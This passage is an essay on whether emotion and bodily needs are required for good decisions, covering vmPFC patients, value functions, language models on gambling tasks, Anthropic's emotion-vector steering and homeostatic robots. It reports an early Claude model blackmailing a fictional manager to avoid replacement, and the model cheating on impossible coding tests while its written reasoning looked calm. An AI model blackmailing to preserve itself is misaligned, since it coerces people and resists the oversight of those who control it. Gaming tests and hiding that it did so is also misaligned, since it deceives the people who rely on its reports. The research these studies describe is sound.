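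The story sounds like EVR's, retold from memory and simplified. EVR had a tumour and his reactions were flat, but there is no evidence that he had lost every emotion. Other patients with similar damage still reacted to sudden noises and took offence at unfair offers. Work by Fellows and Farah suggests that the vmPFC stores and updates values. If so, Sutskever's comparison becomes more plausible, because damage there should impair decisions whether or not the patient feels anything.

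Sutskever explained that a value function lets a model learn before it finishes a problem. The simplest training method grades only the finished solution, which may take hundreds of thousands of steps, and applies that grade equally to every step. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, with a value function, a model that gives up on a line of proof after a thousand steps could learn immediately that starting it was a mistake.

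He also said that value functions did not play a very prominent role in current training. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an example. During training, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's credit is its score minus the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25, so before any rescaling each right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every step in a right answer gets the same credit, including wrong turns the model later corrected. The average is a crude estimate of value at the starting point, but it doesn't show whether a partly written answer is on course.

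Other methods do use learned estimates. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a value function in 2022, and some researchers train separate models to score each step of a solution. Patel suggested that a language model acting as a judge might also count as a value function. That seems right if the model judges unfinished work, but if it only grades the final answer, it supplies the reward. The leading companies publish few details of how they train their newest models, so it is hard to tell how much has changed since the interview.

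Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks anything one can do with them is also possible without them, "just more slowly". So he does not treat this counterpart of emotion as strictly necessary for intelligence. His remark is compatible with the guidance claim, which is only about agents with limited time and knowledge. Such an agent can miss a deadline if a task takes three years instead of two minutes.

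But he was talking about training, and a model trained without a value function can still choose quickly afterwards. Training has changed which words it tends to write next, much as AlphaZero's training changed which moves it tends to consider. A quick evaluation can therefore be a habit, with no separate signal that anyone could call a feeling.

Sutskever also suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that this may matter for being effective in the world. Patel was impressed that emotions are so useful despite being fairly simple. Sutskever replied that simple things tend to be useful in a very broad range of situations. But he said hunger may be a signal that now misguides people, because it developed when food was scarce.

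### Goals with few signs of progress

The argument from shortcuts does place a limit on goals, because a goal can be much harder to reach without feedback along the way. Consider a lock with eight dials and ten digits on each, which has 100 million combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all eight digits are right, a burglar with no other information will need about 50 million tries on average. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, he can solve them one at a time, which takes about 44 tries on average and never more than 80. The clicks greatly improve his chances, even though his goal and his intelligence are the same in both cases.

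In the same way, an agent has more trouble pursuing a goal if nothing along the way shows whether it is getting closer. DeepMind's early game-playing program, described in 2015, learned dozens of Atari video games but scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a skull before earning any points, and random moves almost never get that far. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI got much further by giving a program an extra reward for reaching scenes it could not yet predict. This kind of artificial curiosity encouraged the program to explore even when it wasn't earning points.

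AlphaZero's reward was sparse too, since it came only at the end of each game. But even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, and AlphaZero could play millions of games and work backwards from the results. An agent that gets only one attempt, or has to wait a century for the outcome, can't learn that way and would have to rely on knowledge from other sources. Greater intelligence probably helps, because an agent that understands the world better can find signs of progress that others miss.

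Strange goals are no more subject to this limit than ordinary ones. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi gets a sign of progress with every digit, and one that counts grains of sand gets one with every grain. Someone who wants her great-grandchildren to live in a just society may never find out whether she helped. She can watch for nearer signs, such as a fairer law or an honest election, but those can mislead her, just as a chess program that only counts pieces will take a queen even if it is then checkmated on the next move.

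## Language models: gambling without a body, and internal emotion representations

Language models are a stronger test of the body claim than chess programs, because people give them problems of almost every kind. A *language model* is a program that is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of human writing, then trained further to act as an assistant. It has no heart or sweat glands, so if choosing well under uncertainty requires bodily signals, it should do badly at the Iowa Gambling Task.

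### Four treasure chests

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models released in 2024 and early 2025 on the game, along with 120 people in Xi'an whose average age was about 20. The original game is famous, so a model could have learned in training which decks to avoid. The researchers therefore replaced the decks with treasure chests, changed the payoffs and rotated the order of the options. Two of the four options still paid more each time but produced a net loss in the long run.

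| Player | Good choices in the last 10 of 80 rounds | Rise in good choices per round (percentage points) | Weight a result keeps after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 0.37 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.47 | 21% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 0.77 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 0.93 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 0.88 | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 1.03 | 88% |

All five models beat the people. Over the whole game, their average scores were between 1.1 and 2.5 standard deviations higher.

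The last column comes from a formula that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices. Each chest has a running value, and when a player opens a chest, its value changes like this:

new value = *A* × old value + reaction to the latest result

The values of the other three chests are multiplied by *A*, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how long a result keeps affecting a chest's value. For the average person *A* was about 0.71, so a penalty kept only 0.71<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 percent, of its weight ten rounds later. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.978, which leaves 80 percent. By this measure the people were more like the short-memory program that keeps drifting back to deck B.

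All the models except GPT-4o also reacted more strongly to penalties than people did, so a system evidently doesn't need a body to weigh losses heavily. The two good chests pay the same on average, and people chose them about equally often. But in the last ten rounds, Claude chose the one with rare, larger penalties 88 percent of the time, while o4-mini chose the one with frequent, smaller penalties 80 percent of the time.

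### A written record instead of a hunch

The comparison was not quite fair to the people, who saw their latest result and running total but had to remember the rest. In every round, the models received a list of all their earlier choices, with the win and any penalty for each. A player with that list can estimate each option's value by adding up its wins and penalties. The models also wrote down a reason before each choice, so they may have done by explicit reasoning what people do with rough impressions. Their success shows that this game doesn't require a body, but it is weaker evidence about the guidance claim.

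The disguise was also rather thin, because players still began with a loan of 2,000 points and got the hint that some options were worse than others. A model trained on accounts of the original experiment might recognise it and treat the high-paying chests as likely to be bad. The models' choices improved during the game, so they can't simply have used a memorised answer from the start, but prior knowledge could have made them give up on the high-paying chests sooner. Researchers could check this by making the high-paying chests the good ones in some games.

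A second game in the same study shows that a player can score well while betting dangerously. A coin is hidden under one of ten boxes, six to nine of which are the same colour. The player picks a colour and bets between 5 and 95 percent of their points. The models nearly always picked the more common colour. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 percent of their points whatever the odds, while people bet more as the odds improved.

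Always betting the maximum gives the highest average score, but one loss reduces 100 points to 5. With a six in ten chance of winning each round, a player has less than a 2 percent chance of winning all eight. In this game everyone went back to 100 points after eight rounds, but EVR had no such reset when he put his savings into the building partnership.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of language models as *agents*, which plan, keep notes and use software tools over many steps, in fields that include health care and finance. Each long, messy job that such an agent does well is evidence against the reply that agents without bodily signals will fail outside closed worlds like chess, and it is stronger evidence than a score in the game with four treasure chests.

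Perhaps the best remaining defence of the body claim is that language models get their judgment from people, who have bodies. The models learn from text that people wrote, and what people write about debts, partners and risks reflects a great deal of fear and regret. The models would then resemble Damasio's as-if loop, except that they never had the real bodily reactions on which he thinks the loop depends. This defence may be right about where the models' evaluations came from, but anyone who uses it gives up the claim that an agent's own body must react, or must have reacted in the past, for the agent to choose well.

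### Do angry models play worse?

Ho and colleagues used the original payoffs to test whether emotion affects how four small, publicly downloadable models play. Each model first wrote a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion, and the scene stayed in the conversation while it played. In 2008, Marieke De Vries and colleagues had found that happy people improved faster than sad people early in the game. On average, emotion had no significant effect on how the models played.

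Anger made a difference in a few cases. After a bad first 20 rounds, the model GPT-oss-20b recovered less in the next 20 if it had written an angry scene. In the simplest set-up, anger led the model Qwen2.5-7B to settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, but GPT-oss-20b to settle later. None of this reliably changed how well the models played afterwards. The study tested so many combinations of model and set-up that a few differences could easily be due to chance. But it ran only 18 games for each combination, so it could also have missed moderate effects.

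The agents' set-up also affected their results. Some received only the record of past rounds, and others also wrote a line of reasoning before each choice. A third group kept short notes on their strategy and revised them as results came in. These agents finished with the highest scores, and their progress was the most like that of people. Such notes serve some of the functions of a somatic marker without involving a body.

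An angry scene at the start of a conversation may have little effect on a model. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) instead changed the internal activity of small models as they made strategic choices, such as whether to cooperate with a rival or accept an unfair offer. This shifted the models' choices, but the shifts were often unstable, and some went in the opposite direction from those seen in people. Emotion can therefore disturb a model's decisions, but this doesn't show that it normally helps to make them.

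### Finding an emotion inside a model

The best-known evidence that emotion matters inside language models comes from Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises their study of one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. While a model processes text, its internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An *emotion vector* is a direction in that space that represents an emotion concept.

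To find these directions, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. Averaging this activity over all the stories about desperation gives a typical "desperate" pattern, but that pattern also includes activity unrelated to desperation, such as the processing of ordinary grammar.

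van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the procedure on two small open models and describe how to remove the unwanted part. They had the models write nine stories for each emotion and 40 neutral texts. Then they found the main directions in which the neutral texts differ from each other, and subtracted whatever part of each emotion's average lay along them. For an average *u* and a single neutral direction *p* of length 1, the emotion vector *v* is:

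*v* = *u* − (*u* · *p*)*p*

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, the average for "desperate" was (5, 3), and neutral texts differed only in the first number. Then *p* is (1, 0) and *u* · *p* is 5, so subtracting (5, 0) leaves (0, 3).

In both models, the main difference among the 171 emotion vectors correlated with how pleasant people rate the emotions. The correlations reached 0.83 and 0.76, compared with 0.81 for Claude, so the pattern isn't unique to Anthropic's training. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test whether the vectors affect what the models do.

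The vectors in Claude respond to more than emotional words. In one test, researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who said they had taken some Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose towards a lethal amount, activity along the "afraid" vector increased and activity along the "calm" vector fell, before Claude began its reply.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

The researchers next listed 64 activities, from the appealing, such as being trusted with something important, to the repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. They gave Claude pairs of activities and recorded which it preferred. The activity of the emotion vectors strongly predicted these choices, and Claude tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the vectors for pleasant emotions.

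The researchers tested for cause and effect by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's internal activity. When they added the vector for a pleasant emotion while Claude was reading an option, Claude preferred that option more. This is the closest thing to a somatic marker that anyone has found in a language model, since a quick signal attached to an option changes how the system ranks it. However, changing Claude's preferences this way doesn't show that they normally form this way. Claude's ordinary preferences might depend on the emotion vectors, or the vectors might mostly reflect a ranking that the model makes in some other way.

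In another experiment, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that a manager was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22 percent of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports a high of 72 percent and a low of zero.

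Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate amount of "anger" led to more blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervousness" also increased blackmail, as if nervousness had been holding the model back.

The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to write a program to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and was highest when Claude considered cheating. It fell once Claude had found a trick that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Claude cheated more when steered with the "desperate" vector and less when steered with "calm". In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

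A signal that builds up with failure and makes a new approach more likely could be useful. Simon's discouragement rule, which ends a search when its methods run out, serves a similar purpose. But in these tasks the new approach was cheating, and an honest agent would have reported that the task was impossible.

Anthropic cautions that none of this shows that a model feels anything. It also reports that the vectors are mostly "local": they represent the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. If Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. This makes them unlike a mood, though it is less of a problem for the comparison with somatic markers, which also need to appear only when an option comes up. But a somatic marker tags an option as good or bad for the person choosing, while the same vector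 in Claude can represent the desperation of the assistant, a manager or a character in a story.

### Emotions, or concepts of emotions?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions, and these changes last for a while. They think Claude does some of the interpreting but not the reorganising, because each step of its processing has the same fixed structure whatever the emotion. In their view, the vectors are concepts of emotions rather than emotions themselves. They don't object to Claude's lack of a body or of conscious feeling.

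The argument from fixed structure is weaker than it looks. Language models have a mechanism, also called attention, that determines how much each earlier word affects the next step, and this changes with the text. Steering with "desperate" might well change it too. A model can also carry a change forward through the words it writes, since it reads them again at every step. Whether emotion vectors reorganise a model's processing is therefore an open question, but researchers could measure it.

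Goldenberg and Gross also point out that brain scans haven't found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, whereas each vector in Claude is a single fixed direction. But the scans compare many people, while Anthropic studied one model. Anthropic's method also averages over many stories, so it would produce one direction for fear even if the model represented each frightening story differently.

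*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues, more basically, that steering doesn't show that the emotions belong to the model. Human writing often connects desperation with reckless acts, so a program that predicts such writing needs to represent desperation. Artificially increasing that representation should make reckless text more likely, whether or not the program has anything like an emotion of its own. On this view, evidence of real emotion would have to be a state that follows the system's own history and circumstances and that the emotion concepts in human text can't fully explain. The rise in "desperate" after each failed attempt partly meets this standard, but human text could also explain it, since people in stories get desperate when they fail repeatedly.

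### A small model with artificial somatic markers

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tried to build somatic markers into Gemma 3 1B, a Google model that is tiny by current standards, with about one billion adjustable numbers. Glover found 310 features of the model's internal activity that appeared with emotional text but not with neutral text. When the model read about an experience, Glover stored the pattern of features that distinguished that experience, and later added the pattern, which Glover calls an *echo*, back into the model's activity.

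The main test was a much simplified version of the gambling game. The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and breakdowns, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. Glover compared four conditions, with 40 answers in each:

| What the model had | Glover's comparison | Good choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A person with amnesia | 20% |
| Echo only | None in nature | 22% |
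| Text describing what had happened | A patient with vmPFC damage | 52% |
| Text and echo | A healthy person | 80% |

Glover concludes that an emotional echo turns knowledge into action, as Damasio thought. The difference between 52 and 80 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are good reasons to doubt Glover's explanation.

Even without any information about the paths, the model strongly preferred blue and tended to pick the first option. When the blue path came first, it made 10 percent good choices with the text alone and 70 percent with the text and the echo. Each order supplied half of the answers, so the totals imply that when the red path came first, the model made about 95 percent good choices with the text alone and 90 percent with both. The echo helped only when the model had to overcome its tendency to pick the first path, or the blue one.

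This makes the model with the text a poor substitute for a patient. EVR could explain in detail what would follow from each option, whereas a system that takes a path because it is blue has a more basic problem than failing to act on its knowledge. The model also still has its emotional features, and reading about injuries may well activate them, so this condition doesn't separate knowledge from emotion, which the comparison with a patient requires. The much larger models that played for treasure chose well from a written record without an added echo.

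The strength of the echo is another problem. Glover tried several strengths and used one that sharply increased good choices, but at that strength about half of the model's responses drifted into irrelevant stories. None of the four conditions added a random pattern of the same strength. Any large disturbance might have weakened the model's habit enough for the text to have an effect.

A much weaker echo did change the model's descriptions. After the model read about a robbery and other misfortunes in an abandoned district, the echo made its stories about a dark residential street more threatening, according to a second model that rated them without knowing the condition. The echo didn't make a sunny marketplace seem more threatening. This pattern is a reasonable imitation of learned fear, but only in the model's writing.

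### Useful signals or inherited habits?

This evidence could mean that emotion-like states help make language models competent, or that they are a byproduct of learning from human text and sometimes impair the models' performance.

Some results favour the first reading. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered models with various emotions and found that some made the models both more capable and safer. An emotion's effect could reverse as its strength increased.

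Other results favour the second. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote each of 900 reasoning problems in six emotional tones. This reduced the accuracy of 18 models by 2 to 10 percentage points, while rewording the problems without emotion had no such effect. Rewriting the emotional versions in neutral language restored most of the lost accuracy. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that putting an emotional remark before a task usually made little difference. The two findings are compatible because a remark before a problem doesn't change the problem's wording. But neither paper shows what the models' emotion vectors were doing, and an angry account of a problem may simply make the numbers harder to pick out.

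Anthropic found that the vectors come from the first stage of training, on human text, but this doesn't settle the question either. A model could pick up a representation of fear from novels and come to rely on it when judging risks, just as people learn their language from others and then use it to think.

Steering has a different limitation in that it mostly shows the effects of too much or too little of one emotion. Similarly, giving a healthy person a large dose of adrenaline would reveal little about whether the normal amount helps. To find out whether a model needs its emotion vectors, researchers have to remove them.

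### Removing the vectors

Removal uses subtraction, much as producing the vectors did. If a model's activity is (5, 3) and emotion lies along the second number, removing emotion leaves (5, 0). Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did this to two small models. They identified directions for eight emotions, removed them all at once from one layer of each model, and had the models judge whether tweets were positive or negative. For comparison, they also removed random directions, changing the activity by the same amount, the kind of control Glover's experiment lacked.

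When the models judged the mood of tweets, removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random directions in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. With sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. The effects on tweets are surprisingly small, since emotion concepts should matter a lot for judging mood. The models may hold the same information in other directions or layers. Khan and colleagues did not test reasoning or decision-making.

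Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tried a different kind of removal in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They looked for neurons whose activity predicts whether a model will get the right answer, which makes these "value neurons" a kind of value function. In a model with seven billion adjustable numbers, they switched off the 1 percent of neurons in one layer that were best at this prediction. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75 percent to 37 percent, though it could still recall facts about as well as before. Doing the same in another layer reduced its accuracy on the mathematics problems to 1 percent. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

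Xu and colleagues are cautious about this result, although it looks like striking support for the guidance claim and even slightly resembles the case of EVR, who kept his knowledge but lost his way in longer tasks. Some of the neurons they switched off may simply be among the most active in the network, so losing them could do general damage. The intact memory for facts doesn't rule this out, because stating a fact takes a few words, while a mathematical solution takes many steps. A fault that spoils one step in 50 would ruin nearly two thirds of 50-step solutions. A neuron that predicts success is also not an emotion, so even if general damage were ruled out, the result would support only the need for evaluation.

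Researchers could separate the two readings by removing the emotion vectors from a highly capable model while it worked, then testing it on facts, mathematics, the gambling game and long, open-ended jobs such as running a simulated business. For comparison, they would also need to remove random directions of the same size, and directions for other concepts that are common in human writing, such as weather or family. If emotion-like states are part of the model's competence, it should come to resemble EVR, answering short questions well but making bad decisions in the simulated business. If they are only inherited concepts, the model should mainly get worse at recognising and describing feelings. It might even do better on the impossible programming tasks, because it would be less likely to cheat.

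The emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotions are, and a model may also use the direction that represents pleasantness as its general scale of good and bad. Removing that direction could ruin the model's decisions by removing evaluation altogether. A second version of the experiment should therefore keep it and remove only what distinguishes fear from anger or desperation. If the model did well in the second version but not in the first, it would need evaluation but not particular emotions. If it did badly in both but recovered with further training, by learning to use other directions for the same purpose, it would have relied on its emotion vectors without needing them.

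## Machines built with bodily needs

The language models that played for treasure chests would have been in the same condition if they had lost every point. Damasio thinks this is a basic difference between AI and living things, and he has helped to design machines that have something to lose. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) complain that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have a goal of its own, to preserve itself.

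Living things keep internal quantities such as temperature and energy within the range needed for survival, a process called *homeostasis*. In Man and Damasio's account, feelings reflect in the mind how well the body is doing this. A machine that regulated its own condition might have an equivalent of feeling, which would give it a motive and a way to judge its actions. They suggest building such machines from soft materials, with sensors in the skin to detect in detail what is happening to the machine. They also predict that these machines would work better across a range of environments, which researchers can test without knowing whether the machines feel anything.

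SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes Man and Damasio's response to the worry that a robot that wants to survive would be dangerous. They say the robot should also know about the feelings of others, and they propose two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy. The blogger finds this optimistic and also doubts that feelings would lead to general intelligence. Many animal species evolved before one became capable of complex abstract thought, so bodily needs are not enough to produce it, though they could still be necessary.

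### What Damasio now thinks AI lacks

Damasio's 2026 book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, is mainly about consciousness. In *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), a Nautilus interview about the book, he says that consciousness grows out of feelings such as hunger and thirst, through which the brain keeps track of the body. His main evidence is that damage to the brainstem, where signals from the body arrive, abolishes consciousness more completely than damage to the cortex does. In his view, AI systems have no such feelings because they have no life to regulate. He allows that a vulnerable robot could become conscious, "but not like our consciousness". Anyone can unplug or smash a robot, but its on and off switches always work the same way, whereas a person grows, ages and dies.

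Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that an unconscious machine would choose badly, though Damasio has made that kind of claim too. According to Undark, his previous book held that AI is limited in its ultimate creativity and intelligence because it leaves out the body. Cooperman (2026), in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*, quotes a milder version from his new book, that feelings "cut through the mud of facts" and bring us closer to what we need to stay alive. This combines the guidance claim with the body claim, and language models that choose well without bodies are evidence against the body claim.

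The new book also describes intelligence as how efficiently we pair feelings with thoughts and memory. By that definition, a machine without feelings has no intelligence, however well it plans. But then the word no longer means practical intelligence, and we can't use the definition to work out what such a machine would be unable to do.

Damasio writes of artificial minds, "They have nothing to lose." He may well be right, but having something to lose doesn't always improve decisions. In the investment game, healthy players became too cautious after losing a dollar.

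### Reward as relief from a need

A value function estimates future reward, but it doesn't explain why anything is rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an outcome is rewarding to an animal when it brings the body closer to its ideal state. They define drive as the distance from that state:

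drive = (|h₁* − h₁|<sup>n</sup> + |h₂* − h₂|<sup>n</sup> + …)<sup>1/m</sup>

reward = drive before − drive after

Here h₁ is the present level of one quantity, such as blood sugar, and h₁* is its set point, the level the body works to maintain. The other terms do the same for temperature, water and so on. If *n* and *m* are both 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin choose *n* > *m* > 1, so that a big shortage counts for much more than several small ones.

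Suppose a robot regulates its battery charge and its temperature, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2.

| Robot's condition | What it does | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units short of charge | Adds 1 unit | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 unit short of charge | Adds 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 unit short of charge | Adds 3 units | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 4 units short and 6 units too hot | Adds 1 unit of charge | 39.4 | 37.1 | 2.3 |
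| 4 units short and 6 units too hot | Cools by 1 unit | 39.4 | 29.7 | 9.7 |

A unit of charge is worth seven times as much to the robot when its battery is low, and overcharging is a punishment. When the robot is also too hot, charging loses most of its value and cooling takes priority, much as hungry animals lose interest in sex.

The formula also makes the robot avoid risking large shortages, which is sensible for something that can die. If one option always leaves it 1 unit short, its drive is 1. If another leaves it 4 units short a quarter of the time and fully charged otherwise, the average shortage is the same but the average drive is 4, so the first option is better.

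Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided that later rewards and deviations count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, a robot that was 4 units short could run down to 8 units short before charging fully. Its rewards would be −48 and then +64, which add up to 16, the same as if it had charged at once, so it would have no reason to charge sooner. With discounting, it earns more by charging straight away.

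An agent that learns can act before a need arises, whereas a thermostat reacts only once the room is cold. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal every day before injecting them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day, they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals became warmer than normal because they had learned to heat up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same.

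Learning by trial and error is risky when an error can be fatal. In another simulation, an agent began 30 units from its set point, not knowing which direction was better. In a million steps of one unit each, it never strayed more than 40 units away. Long runs of steps in the wrong direction are unlikely, and each time the agent turned back, it had already learned that moving outwards was punishing. But this works only if danger increases gradually, so it wouldn't protect a robot at the top of a flight of stairs.

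### A network that feeds on digits

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a small neural network with something at stake. It learns to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits also affect its *learning rate*, which is how much it changes in response to each example. If the rate is very low, the network can't keep up with new information, and if it is very high, the network changes too much each time to learn anything reliably.

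The rate starts at 0.005. Every hundred images or so, the network has a chance to adjust it:

1. It looks at an image and names the digit, say a 7.
2. Digits from 5 to 9 raise the learning rate by 0.0005 and digits from 0 to 4 lower it by the same amount, so the 7 offers an increase.
3. The network simulates training on its recent images at the higher rate and at its present rate, and checks which version of itself labels them better.
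4. If the higher rate does better, the network "ingests" the 7 and its rate goes up. Otherwise it rejects the digit and nothing changes.

The researchers then made the world unstable by repeatedly picking two digits and swapping their labels. After one swap, every picture of a 0 counts as a "nine" and every picture of a 9 as a "zero". The two digits' effects on the learning rate swap too, so a picture that used to slow the network's learning now speeds it up.

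When the labels never changed, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The needy network was only slightly worse, and the gap stayed small up to about ten label swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every hundred images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the needy one kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate drifted at random, had erratic accuracy.

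Man and colleagues also alternated calm periods with stormy ones. The needy network had the best average accuracy but did relatively poorly in the later calm periods, because it had raised its rate during the storms and mostly failed to lower it afterwards.

Man and colleagues conclude that vulnerability can help a learner adapt. Their results show that adjusting the learning rate is useful in a changing world, but they compared their design with a weak baseline. The ordinary network's rate was fixed at 0.005, which suits a stable world. They did not test their design against Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of each change automatically, although they doubt that such methods suit a world that keeps changing.

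The network may also not have been very vulnerable. Man and colleagues say that if it misidentifies a digit, it may wrongly predict what the digit will do to it. But in their pseudocode, the digit's effect depends on the label the network gives it. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, it gets the rate increase that a 7 would bring, and only after checking that an increase would help. It is like a forager who can't be poisoned by a toadstool as long as she believes it is a mushroom. Mistakes can still distort which changes the network considers, but the useful part of the design seems to be the regular check on whether a different rate would work better. Testing a network that made the same check, but chose by coin toss whether to try a higher or a lower rate, would show whether the digits' effect on the network adds anything. The network with the wandering rate doesn't settle this, because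 its changes were random and made without the check.

Man and colleagues distinguish their network from ordinary reinforcement learning by saying, "The object of the game is simply to keep playing the game." Yet the network evaluates each change by how well it would label the images, and the researchers supply the labels, so its well-being is defined as success at a task they gave it.

### From vulnerability to care

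Christov-Moore, Juliani and eight colleagues, including Damasio, make a more ambitious argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They claim that the right kind of body could make an agent both adaptable and kind. They start from two conditions borrowed from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The first is that the agent is part of the world, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and even the machinery it uses to make decisions. The second is that the agent drifts towards states from which it can't recover unless it works to avoid them.

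An agent that wants to last under these conditions should try to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues express this as *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3. If a broken wheel leaves it only two rooms, its empowerment falls to 1, and if it is wrecked and can do nothing, its empowerment is 0.

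To keep its options open for years, the agent needs to understand what causes what. That knowledge carries over to new situations better than a habit learned for one task. The agent also depends on others, who can repair it, share information with it or obstruct it. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that helping others will often be the best way for the agent to protect its own future. They also suggest that it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, because the boundary between an embodied agent and the rest of the world isn't fixed.

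The step from usefulness to care is the weakest in the argument. A robot that looks after its mechanic because it needs repairs has a reason to stop once it can repair itself. The argument works best for agents that depend on each other about equally, but people worry most about AI systems that might stop depending on anyone.

Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and one result they cite points the other way. In a simulation where two agents both had to meet their needs to survive, an agent that could only observe its partner's condition didn't help. It helped only when the partner's distance from its set point was part of the agent's own drive.

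Robots with the same body and needs can treat a partner differently, depending on how their designer defines reward. Suppose a robot is 1 unit short of charge and its partner is 4 units short. If the robot gives away 1 unit, its own drive rises from 1 to 4 and its partner's falls from 16 to 9. A robot that counts only its own drive would get a reward of −3 for sharing, so it keeps the charge. One that adds the two drives together would get −3 + 7 = 4, so it shares. If the designer instead subtracts the partner's drive, the robot would get −3 − 7 = −10 for sharing and would be rewarded when its partner's drive rises.

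Knowing that a partner was hungry didn't make the simulated agents generous. The designers had to make the partner's hunger matter to the agents. This casts doubt on Man and Damasio's suggestion that robots will be safe if they know about others' feelings.

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect embodied agents to avoid drastic, irreversible actions and to have motives that people can understand. They warn that AI systems that become powerful without vulnerable bodies may have "fundamentally alien" motives. This is a reason to give machines bodily needs, but it assumes that an agent without them could be powerful and pursue goals unrelated to biological life. The argument therefore does not support the goal-limit claim.

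### Do needs determine goals?

Man and Damasio asked whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. The designers of a machine with needs still choose its goals, because they decide which quantities it regulates and where the set points are. Keramati and Gutkin's formula works for any quantity *h* that a sensor can measure. If *h* is battery charge, the robot looks for a socket. If *h* is the number of paperclips in a warehouse and the set point is a billion, the robot makes paperclips, and it is rewarded for each one that brings *h* closer to the set point.

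Man and colleagues would call the second robot homeostatic in name only. They criticise earlier systems that kept arbitrary quantities within a range but were unaffected themselves if they failed. A shortage of paperclips doesn't damage the robot, but its owners could easily make it harmful by cutting the robot's power whenever stocks run low. A factory similarly makes workers' income depend on their output when it pays them by the piece.

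A better reply is that designers can't set real vulnerability at will. Bearings wear out and batteries fail in the heat. A robot left alone on another planet for ten years has to respond to these problems or it will stop working. This constraint makes a physical robot a better test of Man and Damasio's idea than a network that reads digits.

A machine can be physically vulnerable without caring whether it is damaged. Water can ruin a phone, for example, but the phone does nothing to avoid rain. A person, or a process of learning or evolution, has to connect the damage with the machine's choices and determine how much it counts. Designers can also make a machine less vulnerable. A robot with a copy of its software stored elsewhere could lose its whole body and continue in a new one.

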